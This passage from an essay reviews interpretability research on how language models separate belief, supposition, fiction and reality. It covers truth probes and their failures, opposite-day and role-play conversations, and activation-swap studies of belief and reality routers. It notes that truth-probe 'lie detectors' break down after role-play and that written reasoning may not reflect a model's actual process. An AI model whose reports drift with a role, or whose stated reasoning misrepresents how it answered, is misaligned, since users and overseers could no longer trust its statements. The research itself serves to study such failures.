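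Lepori and colleagues tested the directions on sentences that were impossible or inconceivable for new reasons. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, but the new ones included a person being born with two wings. One of the new inconceivable sentences described a laptop buying a teacher. For comparison, they sorted the sentences by output probability, which is how likely the model is to produce each sentence word by word. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories tested at least as well as output probability did, and sometimes much better. Results were mixed in six smaller models.

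The advantage was clearest for sentences designed to mislead. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, but its words often occur together. "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is odd but possible. The directions reliably separated the nonsensical sentences from the possible ones, while output probability was systematically misleading. So these models have information about which events make sense, and their output probabilities don't reflect it.

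People sometimes disagree about what is possible, and the directions partly predict how much. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict how people would classify a sentence from its position along three of the directions, and another that used only output probability. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from output probability |
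|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Beyond these examples, the directions gave better predictions overall on all three sets of human judgements. Lepori and colleagues fitted the predictions to people's answers, so the match shows that the relevant information is easy to extract, but not that the model would draw the line where people do.

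They also have preliminary evidence that the directions can affect what a model writes. When Gemma-2-2B continued the sentence "Someone measured the furniture using a", its completions mentioned a tape measure and a ruler. When they shifted its activations towards "impossible", the completions mentioned a telescope and a microscope. But some of the shifted outputs were garbled, so the stranger completions might have come from damage to the model's activations.

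Plausibility is a property of the content, though, not of the attitude. Ana's belief that it is raining and Carla's supposition that it is raining are equally plausible. A direction that tracks plausibility could help a model recognise a story about dragons as fantasy, but it couldn't separate a belief from a supposition with the same content.

### Neither true nor false

Our toy probe has to classify every statement as true or false, even one about a place that doesn't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third category, "neither". They wrote thousands of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether this is true, so it should have no more support for the statement than for its negation.

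Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared several kinds of probe on 16 open models. The probes trained only on true and false statements could abstain when the evidence was unclear, but they often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The researchers then trained three probes, each separating one category from the other two, and combined their scores. The combined probe could also use any token in a statement, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" depends on a word before the full stop. It classified statements better than the two-way probes, including when they trained it on one subject, such as cities, and tested it on another, such as medicines.

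They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they are in the toy example. The two directions effectively spanned 1.93 dimensions on average, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 is the maximum. Some of this may come from the study's design, because the "true" probe has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones. But the result is still evidence against picturing "neither" as the midpoint of a line from false to true.

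The third category, "neither", covers statements about which the model has no information. Supposing is different, because Carla may know that it is dry, in which case what she supposes is false. Part of what the probe detects may be that a name like "Staakess" is strange.

Dies and colleagues tested whether familiar fiction affects a model differently from unfamiliar claims. They added fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (SpongeBob's cartoon home), and compared them with invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." One set of invented statements matched the spelling patterns of the real statements, and another matched those of the fictional ones.

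They put 100 statements of one kind before a question about a real fact, and asked 21 models whether the fact was true, false or neither. The table shows how often models stopped calling a fact true when these statements were added. The figures are medians across models.

| Statements before the question | Facts about cities | Facts about words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with the spelling patterns of real statements | 51% | 49% |
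| Invented, with the spelling patterns of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the fiction | 17% | 29% |

One explanation is that models recognise familiar fiction and keep it apart from what they take to be real, but can't tell how to treat a hundred claims about unknown places. That would be a kind of quarantine, though an imperfect one. However, the question also offered "neither" as an answer, and a long list of unknown names may have made that answer seem more appropriate. The models could then have answered differently without any change in what they took to be true.

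Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes. They relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real facts it no longer classified as true. The corresponding rates stayed below 2% for cities and 8% for words. Relabelling doesn't change the model, only where the researchers draw the line through its activations. The low rates show that this line hardly has to move, but they are not evidence that the model's beliefs are stable.

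### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, separated what is true from what the model should say. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They recorded the model's activations as it processed each answer, one true and one false, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They called the direction the probe learned "factuality".

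In the test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. Two examples followed, one of which affirmed that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was mostly reversing its answers as instructed. On the factuality direction, true and false answers became harder to separate after the instruction, and after the examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics, which the researchers had found in the same way, also reversed.

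The direction had much more likely been tracking which answer was appropriate than what Gemma believed. Taken at face value, the probe would imply that Gemma now believed the opposite of what it had believed a moment earlier. But to give the wrong answer so consistently, the model had to use the right one. If it had lost its knowledge, it would have been right about half the time.

Lampinen and colleagues next trained a probe on examples from both ordinary conversation and opposite day. They found a direction along which true answers stayed on the same side whether or not the game was on. Gemma's activations therefore still contained information about what was true while it was answering falsely. Quarantine requires at least this, because a player can't stop the game and answer in earnest without access to the real answer.

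### Conversations with a part to play

Even the improved direction reversed in some conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, published by other researchers, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Accuracy on general facts barely changed, at 95.0% after either script. But accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness after the first script, and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras after the second. On these questions, the answers the researchers had labelled false now scored as more factual.

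This fits a change of belief better than opposite day does. A person who becomes convinced that chakras are real changes her mind about chakras and not about sound in a vacuum. However, Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and several of their other results support them:

- When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker.
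- After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had asked for as a story, the direction hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still much less than in the conversations.
- When they added an exchange to the chakras script in which the user revealed that this had been an evaluation and the model criticised its own answers, the scores moved much of the way back.

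The argument between the two copies is the best evidence, since it would be strange for a belief to change every time the speaker changed. The stories also show that reading false claims isn't enough to reverse the direction. After a story, the model answers as the Assistant who wrote it. After the chakras conversation, it answers as the character who believes in chakras, so we learn something about that character. This explanation is simpler than saying that quarantine works for stories and fails for role-play.

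The results don't settle whether anything lies behind the character. If a model can realise a character, in Chalmers's sense, its beliefs about chakras might really change while it does so. If it only plays the character, its internal states should still carry information about what is true. After opposite day, the researchers found this information by training a probe on examples from the game. A similar test here would train a probe on examples from many role-played conversations and check whether it classifies answers correctly in new ones. If it didn't, we would have more reason to think that the model no longer represented the true answer, though a more complex probe might still find it.

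Other reasons for caution are that Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and that the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed, which is one reason they added questions about chakras. They also read the activations after supplying the answer, so they couldn't test whether those activations had produced it. In a separate experiment, they changed activations before the answer, along a direction that made Gemma more likely to say yes to the questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same change made Gemma more likely to say no.

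### Separating a judgement from its expression

In opposite day, the first probe had mixed up the model's view of the facts with the way it had to express that view. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, developed a way to separate the two. They had a model judge the correctness of the same proposed answer to a question under different instructions. One instruction asked for "Yes" or "No", for example, and another for "A" or "B". Since the answer being judged stayed the same, any consistent difference in the activations should come from the instruction.

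They collected these differences over many questions and found the few directions, typically about eight, that accounted for most of them. If E is a matrix whose columns are these directions and w is the direction of the original probe, the corrected direction is

w′ = w − EEᵀw.

This removes the part of w that lies along the directions in E. In the toy example, w is (3, −1). If a change of instruction altered only the second number, the direction to remove would be (0, 1), and w′ would be (3, 0). The second number would then no longer affect the score.

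E can be found without labels showing which answers are correct, but Jang and colleagues trained the probe on either those labels or the model's own verdicts.

They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The original probe reached 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the original probe fell to 0.650, while the corrected probe reached 0.802. Reversing the meanings of "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect, and the correction raised the result from 0.640 to 0.781. The correction helped more when models judged whether a response was safe, raising the result from 0.480 to 0.891 when that question was negated.

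The problem also arises late in the model's processing. Halfway through the layers, the original probe did about equally well on the ordinary and negated versions of the question. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 on the ordinary version and 0.632 on the negated one. The models seem to assess the answer first and then determine how to express that assessment.

Jang and colleagues did not test opposite-day games, role-play or long conversations. Their method may well work for opposite day, which is close to reversing what "Yes" and "No" mean. I expect role-play to be harder. In the chakras conversation, the direction reversed for questions about chakras but not for general facts, so a general change in how Gemma expressed its answers can't explain the reversal. The probe that Lampinen and colleagues had trained to withstand opposite day still failed in that conversation.

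### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Levinstein and Herrmann made a well-known case against truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They tested two methods. One trains a small neural network on statements labelled true or false by people. The other, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. Their empirical objection was that seemingly successful probes failed in basic ways on new material, such as negated statements.

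Their conceptual objection would apply even if the probes had passed. A probe trained on labels learns whatever matches the labels, which may not be what the model believes. Searching without labels doesn't solve this, because truth isn't the only property that a statement and its negation can't share. If a statement is widely accepted, its negation usually isn't, so the search could just as easily find a direction that tracks popular opinion.

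Lampinen and colleagues' results add to the empirical objection. They ran Contrast-Consistent Search 100 times and kept the 70 resulting directions that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly with no prior conversation. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, even on general questions.

The best reply combines better probes with a different source of labels. The work on negated questions and invented statements shows that some of the early failures were faults of particular probes. To answer the point about labels, Jang and colleagues trained a version of their probe on the model's own "Yes" and "No" verdicts. They then tested it on cases where the model contradicted itself, for instance by answering "Yes" both when asked whether an answer was correct and when asked whether it was incorrect. The corrected probe, applied to activations from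 the negated question, still predicted the verdict on the ordinary question with a score of 0.953. It was therefore tracking something about the model that stayed the same even when the model's answers contradicted each other, and it had learned to do so without labels based on anyone else's view of the facts.

This reply is largely convincing, but a model's verdict on an ordinary question may also reflect what people usually say, or what the Assistant would say. Researchers could test this with popular misconceptions that a model repeats when it answers quickly but corrects when it has time to reason. A probe for the model's considered judgement should disagree with the quick answers.

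The reply also leaves open how the model uses the information, which is the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. If a model has read that it is dry in Oslo and is imagining rain there, a probe might correctly read off that it is dry even as the model tells someone leaving home to take an umbrella. Quarantine would then have failed even though the information was present in the model's internal states.

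Some researchers have tested whether models use a truth direction by changing activations along it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that this affected the probability of a correct ending to a statement more than that of a random one. The effect was almost as strong for one of the two-way probes as for their own, although that probe was much worse at classifying new statements. So a direction can influence what a model writes without being a good guide to what it takes to be true. Jang and colleagues shifted verdicts as expected, but going from their strongest push towards "incorrect" to their strongest push towards "correct" raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points. Both experiments changed how a model completes or judges a statement, but not whether it treats the same statement as a fact or as a supposition.

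## Interventions that separate a stored value from its context

To find out what a model relies on when it answers, researchers can copy part of its activations from one text into another and see how the answer changes. They have done this with short stories about what characters believe, and more recently with texts about paintings, hypotheses and the past.

### How a model looks up a belief

Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. A model asked what Carla believes the cup contains should answer "coffee". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how three open models, with 14 billion to 405 billion parameters, answer such questions.

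Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the jar and the beer each get a "first" label, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a "second" label. As the model reads the word "coffee", it adds the labels for Carla and the cup to the activations at that word. The model then answers the question in two steps, which they call lookbacks. It first uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the matching drink's label, "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

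To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then took the activations at the last token before the answer in the second story and copied them into the first. If those activations already carried the drink itself, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they carried only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea". The answer "beer" is good evidence for the two steps, because it is hard to see why else the model would give it.

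The model needs another lookback if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which he couldn't. Between layers 24 and 31, copying the activations for only the sentence about who could see whom, or only the later question, didn't work, but copying both did. This suggests that the sentence and the question carry matching labels, which the model uses to connect them. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what information the model then retrieves.

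In the story about the drinks, Carla's belief is true, since the cup does contain coffee. So the experiment shows how a model keeps track of who knows what, but it doesn't test a case where a belief conflicts with reality.

### Swapping one colour

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". To find the part of the activations that holds the colour, the paper uses distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

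The method needs a second text, called the donor, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green. In reality the bowl is brown." We copy part of the activations at "green" into the activations at "blue" in the first text, then ask the model what Anna thinks. If it answers "green", the part we copied is enough to control the answer.

The method copies the donor's position along a direction. Copying individual activations is usually no use, because each can carry several kinds of information and one kind can be spread over many of them. Suppose a model has only two activations at each word, (−1, 7) at "blue" and (6, 8) at "green", and the colour lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To find a word's position, we multiply its first activation by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results. This gives 5 for "blue" and 10 for "green". To move "blue" to the position of the donor, "green", we add 5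 times the direction, or (3, 4), and get (2, 11). Anything at right angles to the colour direction stays as it was.

Real experiments usually copy several directions at once. If h stands for the activations in the first text, d for the donor's, and R for a matrix whose columns are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the new activations are

h′ = h + RRᵀ(d − h).

The search starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them over many pairs of texts so that the swap produces the donor's answer more often. The model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the subspace defined by these directions on new texts. They also test random subspaces of the same size, because copying almost anything can sometimes change an answer.

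### A value slot and two routers

Steele and colleagues ran the search on models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They trained one subspace at the colour words to control the answer about Anna's belief and another to control the answer about reality, then tried each on the other question. The subspace trained on belief moved the reality answer by 89 to 95% as much as it moved the belief answer. The reverse transfer was similar, though slightly lower in OLMo-2 (85%). The result held at five depths in a Qwen model, and when materials replaced colours.

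They call this subspace the value slot. It is like the line for "colour" on two copies of the same form, one about Anna's belief and one about the real cup. It isn't one place in the model, since "blue" and "red" are different words in the text and each has its own activations.

The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, then Carol should think that the cup is blue. In models without chat training, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, each with 74 to 97% of its usual effect. In a chat-trained Qwen model, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model can put a stated belief in the slot directly but uses the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues described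 to put an inferred belief there.

If the slot doesn't distinguish the blue of Anna's belief from the real red, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. The incomplete sentence "The cup is" doesn't mention Anna, and the models usually completed it with the real colour, red. The researchers then copied a subspace into its last token from a separate text about a belief, for example that a bowl is green. The answer should change to green if the copied part carried a colour, and to Anna's blue if it only selected beliefs over reality. It changed to blue in 100% of cases.

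The researchers call the subspace that does this a router. A reality router worked equally well in the other direction, changing answers about Anna's belief from blue to red. The two routers are largely separate, since using one in place of the other had at most 28% of the effect. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, the researchers had decided to count anything under 30% as separate.

In a further test, the researchers removed a router while each model was answering, without copying anything from another text. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer.

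| Model and question | Normally | Without the router for that question |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, what Anna believes | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2, what is real | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, what Anna believes | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B, what is real | 77% | 2% |

Removing the other router or a random subspace had little effect. Without the belief router, the models tended to give the real colour when asked about Anna. Nguyen and Salim found a similar error in intact models, which often answer a question about what a user believes by checking whether the belief is true. It would be interesting to see whether the belief router is less active in those cases. Without the reality router, the models tended to report Anna's false belief as the real colour, as we would expect if quarantine had failed.

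### Paintings, hypotheses and yesterday

A supposition is more like a hypothesis or a story than like someone else's belief. Steele, Wen and Han's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), covers nine kinds of context, including dreams, films, reported speech and the past. One of the texts describes a real blue cup and a green one in a painting, and another describes the colour the cup would be "if things were different". The main experiments used three models from different families, each with about 3 billion parameters.

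The researchers trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheses, to change which colour the model gave. They then applied it unchanged to other kinds, such as beliefs and statements about yesterday. Since random subspaces also changed some answers, they measured success with a transfer index:

transfer index = (flip rate in the new context − random flip rate) / (flip rate in the original context − random flip rate).

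The flip rate is the share of answers that change as intended. Suppose the subspace has a flip rate of 1.00 in the kind of context it was trained on and 0.83 in another kind, while a random subspace has a flip rate of 0.37. The index is then (0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37) = 0.46 / 0.63, or about 0.73. A subspace that did no better than a random one would score 0, and one that worked equally well in both kinds of context would score 1.

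| Model | Transfer index | Range over three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662 to 0.741 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 only just reached this on average, and each fell below it in at least one run. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well. But one trained on statements about the past also controlled statements about the future, flipping 81 to 90% of answers, compared with about 30% for a random subspace.

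The Qwen results call for caution partly because the researchers made the swaps at layer 34 of 36, after the layers that do most to write the colour into the output (31 to 33). A swap that late might replace an answer that is almost finished. However, when the researchers copied from a painting of a different colour, Qwen usually gave the colour from its own text and rarely the donor's, which is partial evidence against this concern. In Falcon3, the swap clearly comes before the model writes the colour, and Falcon3 has the lowest index.

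According to Steele and colleagues, belief and reality have separate routers, while contexts other than reality, such as beliefs and hypotheses, share one. They leave open whether two such contexts also have separate routers. This matters for supposition because, if the shared router signals only "not reality", it could keep Carla's supposition apart from the facts but not from Ana's belief. Sharing a subspace doesn't show that the signal is this coarse, though, because blue and green share the value slot and differ in their positions within it.

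To test whether the router distinguishes hypotheses from beliefs, we could give a model a text in which the cup is really red, Anna believes it is blue, and it would be green if things were different. We would then copy the router from an unrelated hypothesis into "The cup is". If the model answered "green", the router would make that distinction. If the model answered "blue" about as often as "green", the router would probably signal only that the context isn't reality.

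Nested contexts provide some evidence that the signal is more specific. A text might report that Alice used to believe the cup was blue and now believes it is red. In Qwen and OLMo-2 models, the router for her past belief did not affect answers about her present one, or vice versa, though both beliefs used the same value slot. The same pattern held for a painting of a photograph and for a painting that someone has a belief about. This resembles Nichols and Stich's suggestion that there can be boxes within boxes. However, models often failed to separate "Anna might believe the cup is blue" from what she actually believes, so they don't set up a separate context for every phrase that calls for one.

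Probes also show that models represent some kinds of context as more alike than others. Steele and colleagues sorted the contexts into four groups: reports of what people believe or say, hypotheses and possibilities, times, and fictions. Probes trained on one kind of context were 89 to 92% accurate on other kinds in the same group, but only 53 to 76% accurate across groups. Belief was no further from hypotheses than from the other groups.

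Steele and colleagues take this to fit Gilles Fauconnier's theory that people interpret all such contexts the same way, by building a "mental space" and placing things in it. Many philosophers and linguists treat belief as special because we can't always swap two names for the same thing in a report of what someone believes. For example, a person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, though both are Venus. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that none of their texts tests this, so the models may still treat belief differently in the cases where the difference matters most.

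### Reporting a colour and applying a rule to it

In all of these experiments, the model names something, usually a colour. But a belief's functional role also includes what a person infers from it. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that assigns blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the recipient it named. The table shows how often each swap changed each answer.

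| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

So copying the contents of the first subspace from a red cup to a blue one would make Qwen identify the blue cup as red but still give it to Anna. The separation is much weaker in Falcon3, where the same kind of swap also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule even without a swap, so its results aren't evidence for or against the separation. The Qwen figures come from a single training run, and the experiment used only one rule.

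If a person said that a cup was red but sorted it with the blue things, we would suspect that she didn't believe it. A functionalist would say that belief normally guides both speech and reasoning, and that her words didn't match her reasoning. This makes the results about routers harder to interpret, because a router controls which colour a model reports, but the model might still reason from the other colour. To find out, researchers would have to combine the experiments by flipping the router in a text about Anna's belief and the real cup, then asking the model who should get the cup.

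The dissociation may have a less interesting explanation. The activations at the word "blue" could carry the colour in two forms, one the model uses to name it and one it uses to apply the rule. The two would conflict only if somebody changed one of them. Steele and colleagues connect their result to findings that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Their experiment shows how this could happen, but not that it does happen when nobody intervenes.

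### A single code with separate attitudes?

The slot and the router could be read as a simple version of what Nichols and Stich propose for people. The same slot would carry both what is believed and what is merely hypothetical, and the router would play the role of the boxes. This reading is more informative than the observation that everything in a model is a pattern of activations, because a subspace trained on beliefs also controls facts. The router also seems to do what a box or a mark has to do, since it changes how the model uses a colour without changing the colour. Likewise, on Fodor's formula, two attitudes can be different relations to the same representation.

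However, the evidence for a single code is weaker than it looks. A model starts with the same numbers for "blue" wherever the word occurs, so we would be surprised if it represented the colour in completely different ways in two neighbouring sentences. The swaps show that the representations stay similar through much of the model's processing. But the slot holds only a colour, or in some texts a material. Nichols and Stich's hypothesis requires representations of whole propositions, such as that the cup is blue, to have the same logical form. The experiments don't test whether the model represents that proposition in the same form when Anna believes it and when it is true.

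The router may also fail to distinguish attitudes. A reader who trusts the text can believe both that Anna believes the cup is blue and that the cup is red. These are two beliefs with different contents. The reader uses the first to answer questions about Anna and the second to answer questions about the cup, without imagining or supposing anything. The router might likewise select among contents in a model while the attitude stays the same.

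Hypotheses come closer to supposition, but the same objection applies. A model can report what colour the cup would be if things were different, just as a child at Leslie's tea party can say which cup would be full. On Langland-Hassan's account, the child needs only ordinary beliefs about the game to do this. A defender of the two-attitude reading could reply that the router selects the bare value "blue", and that the slot does not mark it as only Anna's belief. But the slot is only part of what the model represents at that word.

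Steele and colleagues found that a probe could tell from the activations at a colour word whether it belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. In a chat-trained Qwen model, the probe was right every time in layers 1 to 28. They reply that this information lies outside the slot. The probe might also be detecting little more than the word "believes" earlier in the sentence. But the model probably needs some information of this kind, because the router can't fetch Anna's colour unless something at or near the two colour words distinguishes them. The separation would then depend on a mark in the text's representation as well as on the slot and the router. A single-code theory can accept this, since Stich and Tarzia treat marks and boxes as equivalent.

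A more basic difficulty is that the models in these experiments only produce a word. None of the experiments gives the model a practical goal and checks what it does, so none is a fixed-desire comparison. For example, an agent might read that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and a user might then ask it to buy a saucer that matches the cup. The agent should buy a red saucer. If flipping the router made it buy a blue one, the router would affect what the agent treats as real when it acts, as well as what it says.

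The models are also small. Larger commercial models answer the same kinds of questions almost perfectly, but the researchers had no access to their activations. The larger models could produce the same answers with a different internal structure, like Iris, the alien whose beliefs and imaginings have separate mechanisms.

### Whether the search finds what the model uses

Distributed alignment search looks for whatever makes a swap work, so it might find something that the model doesn't normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm for its task if the match can be arbitrarily complicated. They also tested untrained language models with random weights on a task that involves working out who receives something when one of two people gives it away. Their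 matches still predicted the effects of swaps with 100% accuracy.

The proof doesn't apply to the simpler matches that Steele and colleagues used, which consist only of directions like the one in our example with two activations. When Sutter and colleagues restricted themselves to such matches, they came close to perfect accuracy only for a fully trained model. The restriction is therefore a safeguard, but it assumes that models store information along directions, which may not always be true.

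Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interventions along even simple directions can mislead. Suppose that a model's first activation is 0 in one text and 4 in another, but later layers ignore it. The second activation is 0 in both texts, though raising it would change the answer. The model answers the two texts differently, but neither activation explains why. If we copy the second text's value along the diagonal between the two activations into the first text, we add 2 to each activation. Raising the second activation from 0 to 2 changes the answer through a pathway that the model wasn't using before the swap.

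Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree about how much this matters. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the practical examples come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their subspaces. Makelov and colleagues themselves think it is less risky to change the activations that each layer passes to the next, which is where Steele and colleagues intervened on the routers.

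The best answer to both worries is the test in which Steele and colleagues removed the routers. Removing an unused pathway should have made little difference, but the models almost entirely stopped giving the right answers. That is good evidence that they rely on the belief and reality routers. However, the test covers only two models, and the evidence for the value slot and for the router shared between contexts still comes mainly from swaps.

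One check on the swaps also failed. Copying the belief router into a question that is already about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers in Qwen models. In Mistral, the result was too close to that for a random subspace to be informative. Steele and colleagues think the texts they copied from produced activations slightly different from those Qwen would normally have when answering such a question. If so, a swap can flip every answer without closely imitating what the model normally does. This is another reason to give more weight to removing the routers than to copying them.

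Both papers appeared in July 2026 and have the same three authors. No other group seems to have published a replication by early October. Earlier work by Prakash and colleagues independently supports the idea that models look back through a text to work out a belief. But Steele and colleagues say that showing whether their router is part of the same process would require a further test on the attention mechanism itself.
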